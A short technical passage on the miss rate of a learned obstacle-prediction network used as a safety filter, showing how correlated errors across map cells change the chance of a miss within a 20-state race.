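Without its safety margin, Vamsi and colleagues' obstacle network has a miss rate of 1.70%. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 20 states would be 29%. A miss doesn't always cause a crash, because the policy may choose a safe action anyway, but a filter is only needed when the policy would choose an unsafe one.

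Errors on a map are unlikely to be independent, because a network that misjudges one narrow gap will probably misjudge the neighbouring cells too. With an average miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 states can range from 1%, if the misses always occur together, to 20%, if they never do. Clustering makes a given race less likely to contain a miss, but a race that contains one is more likely to contain several. An average of 1% could come from a predictor that misses one dangerous state in a hundred on every map, or from one that misses none on 99 maps and all of them on the hundredth, so the test should report the miss rate for each map.
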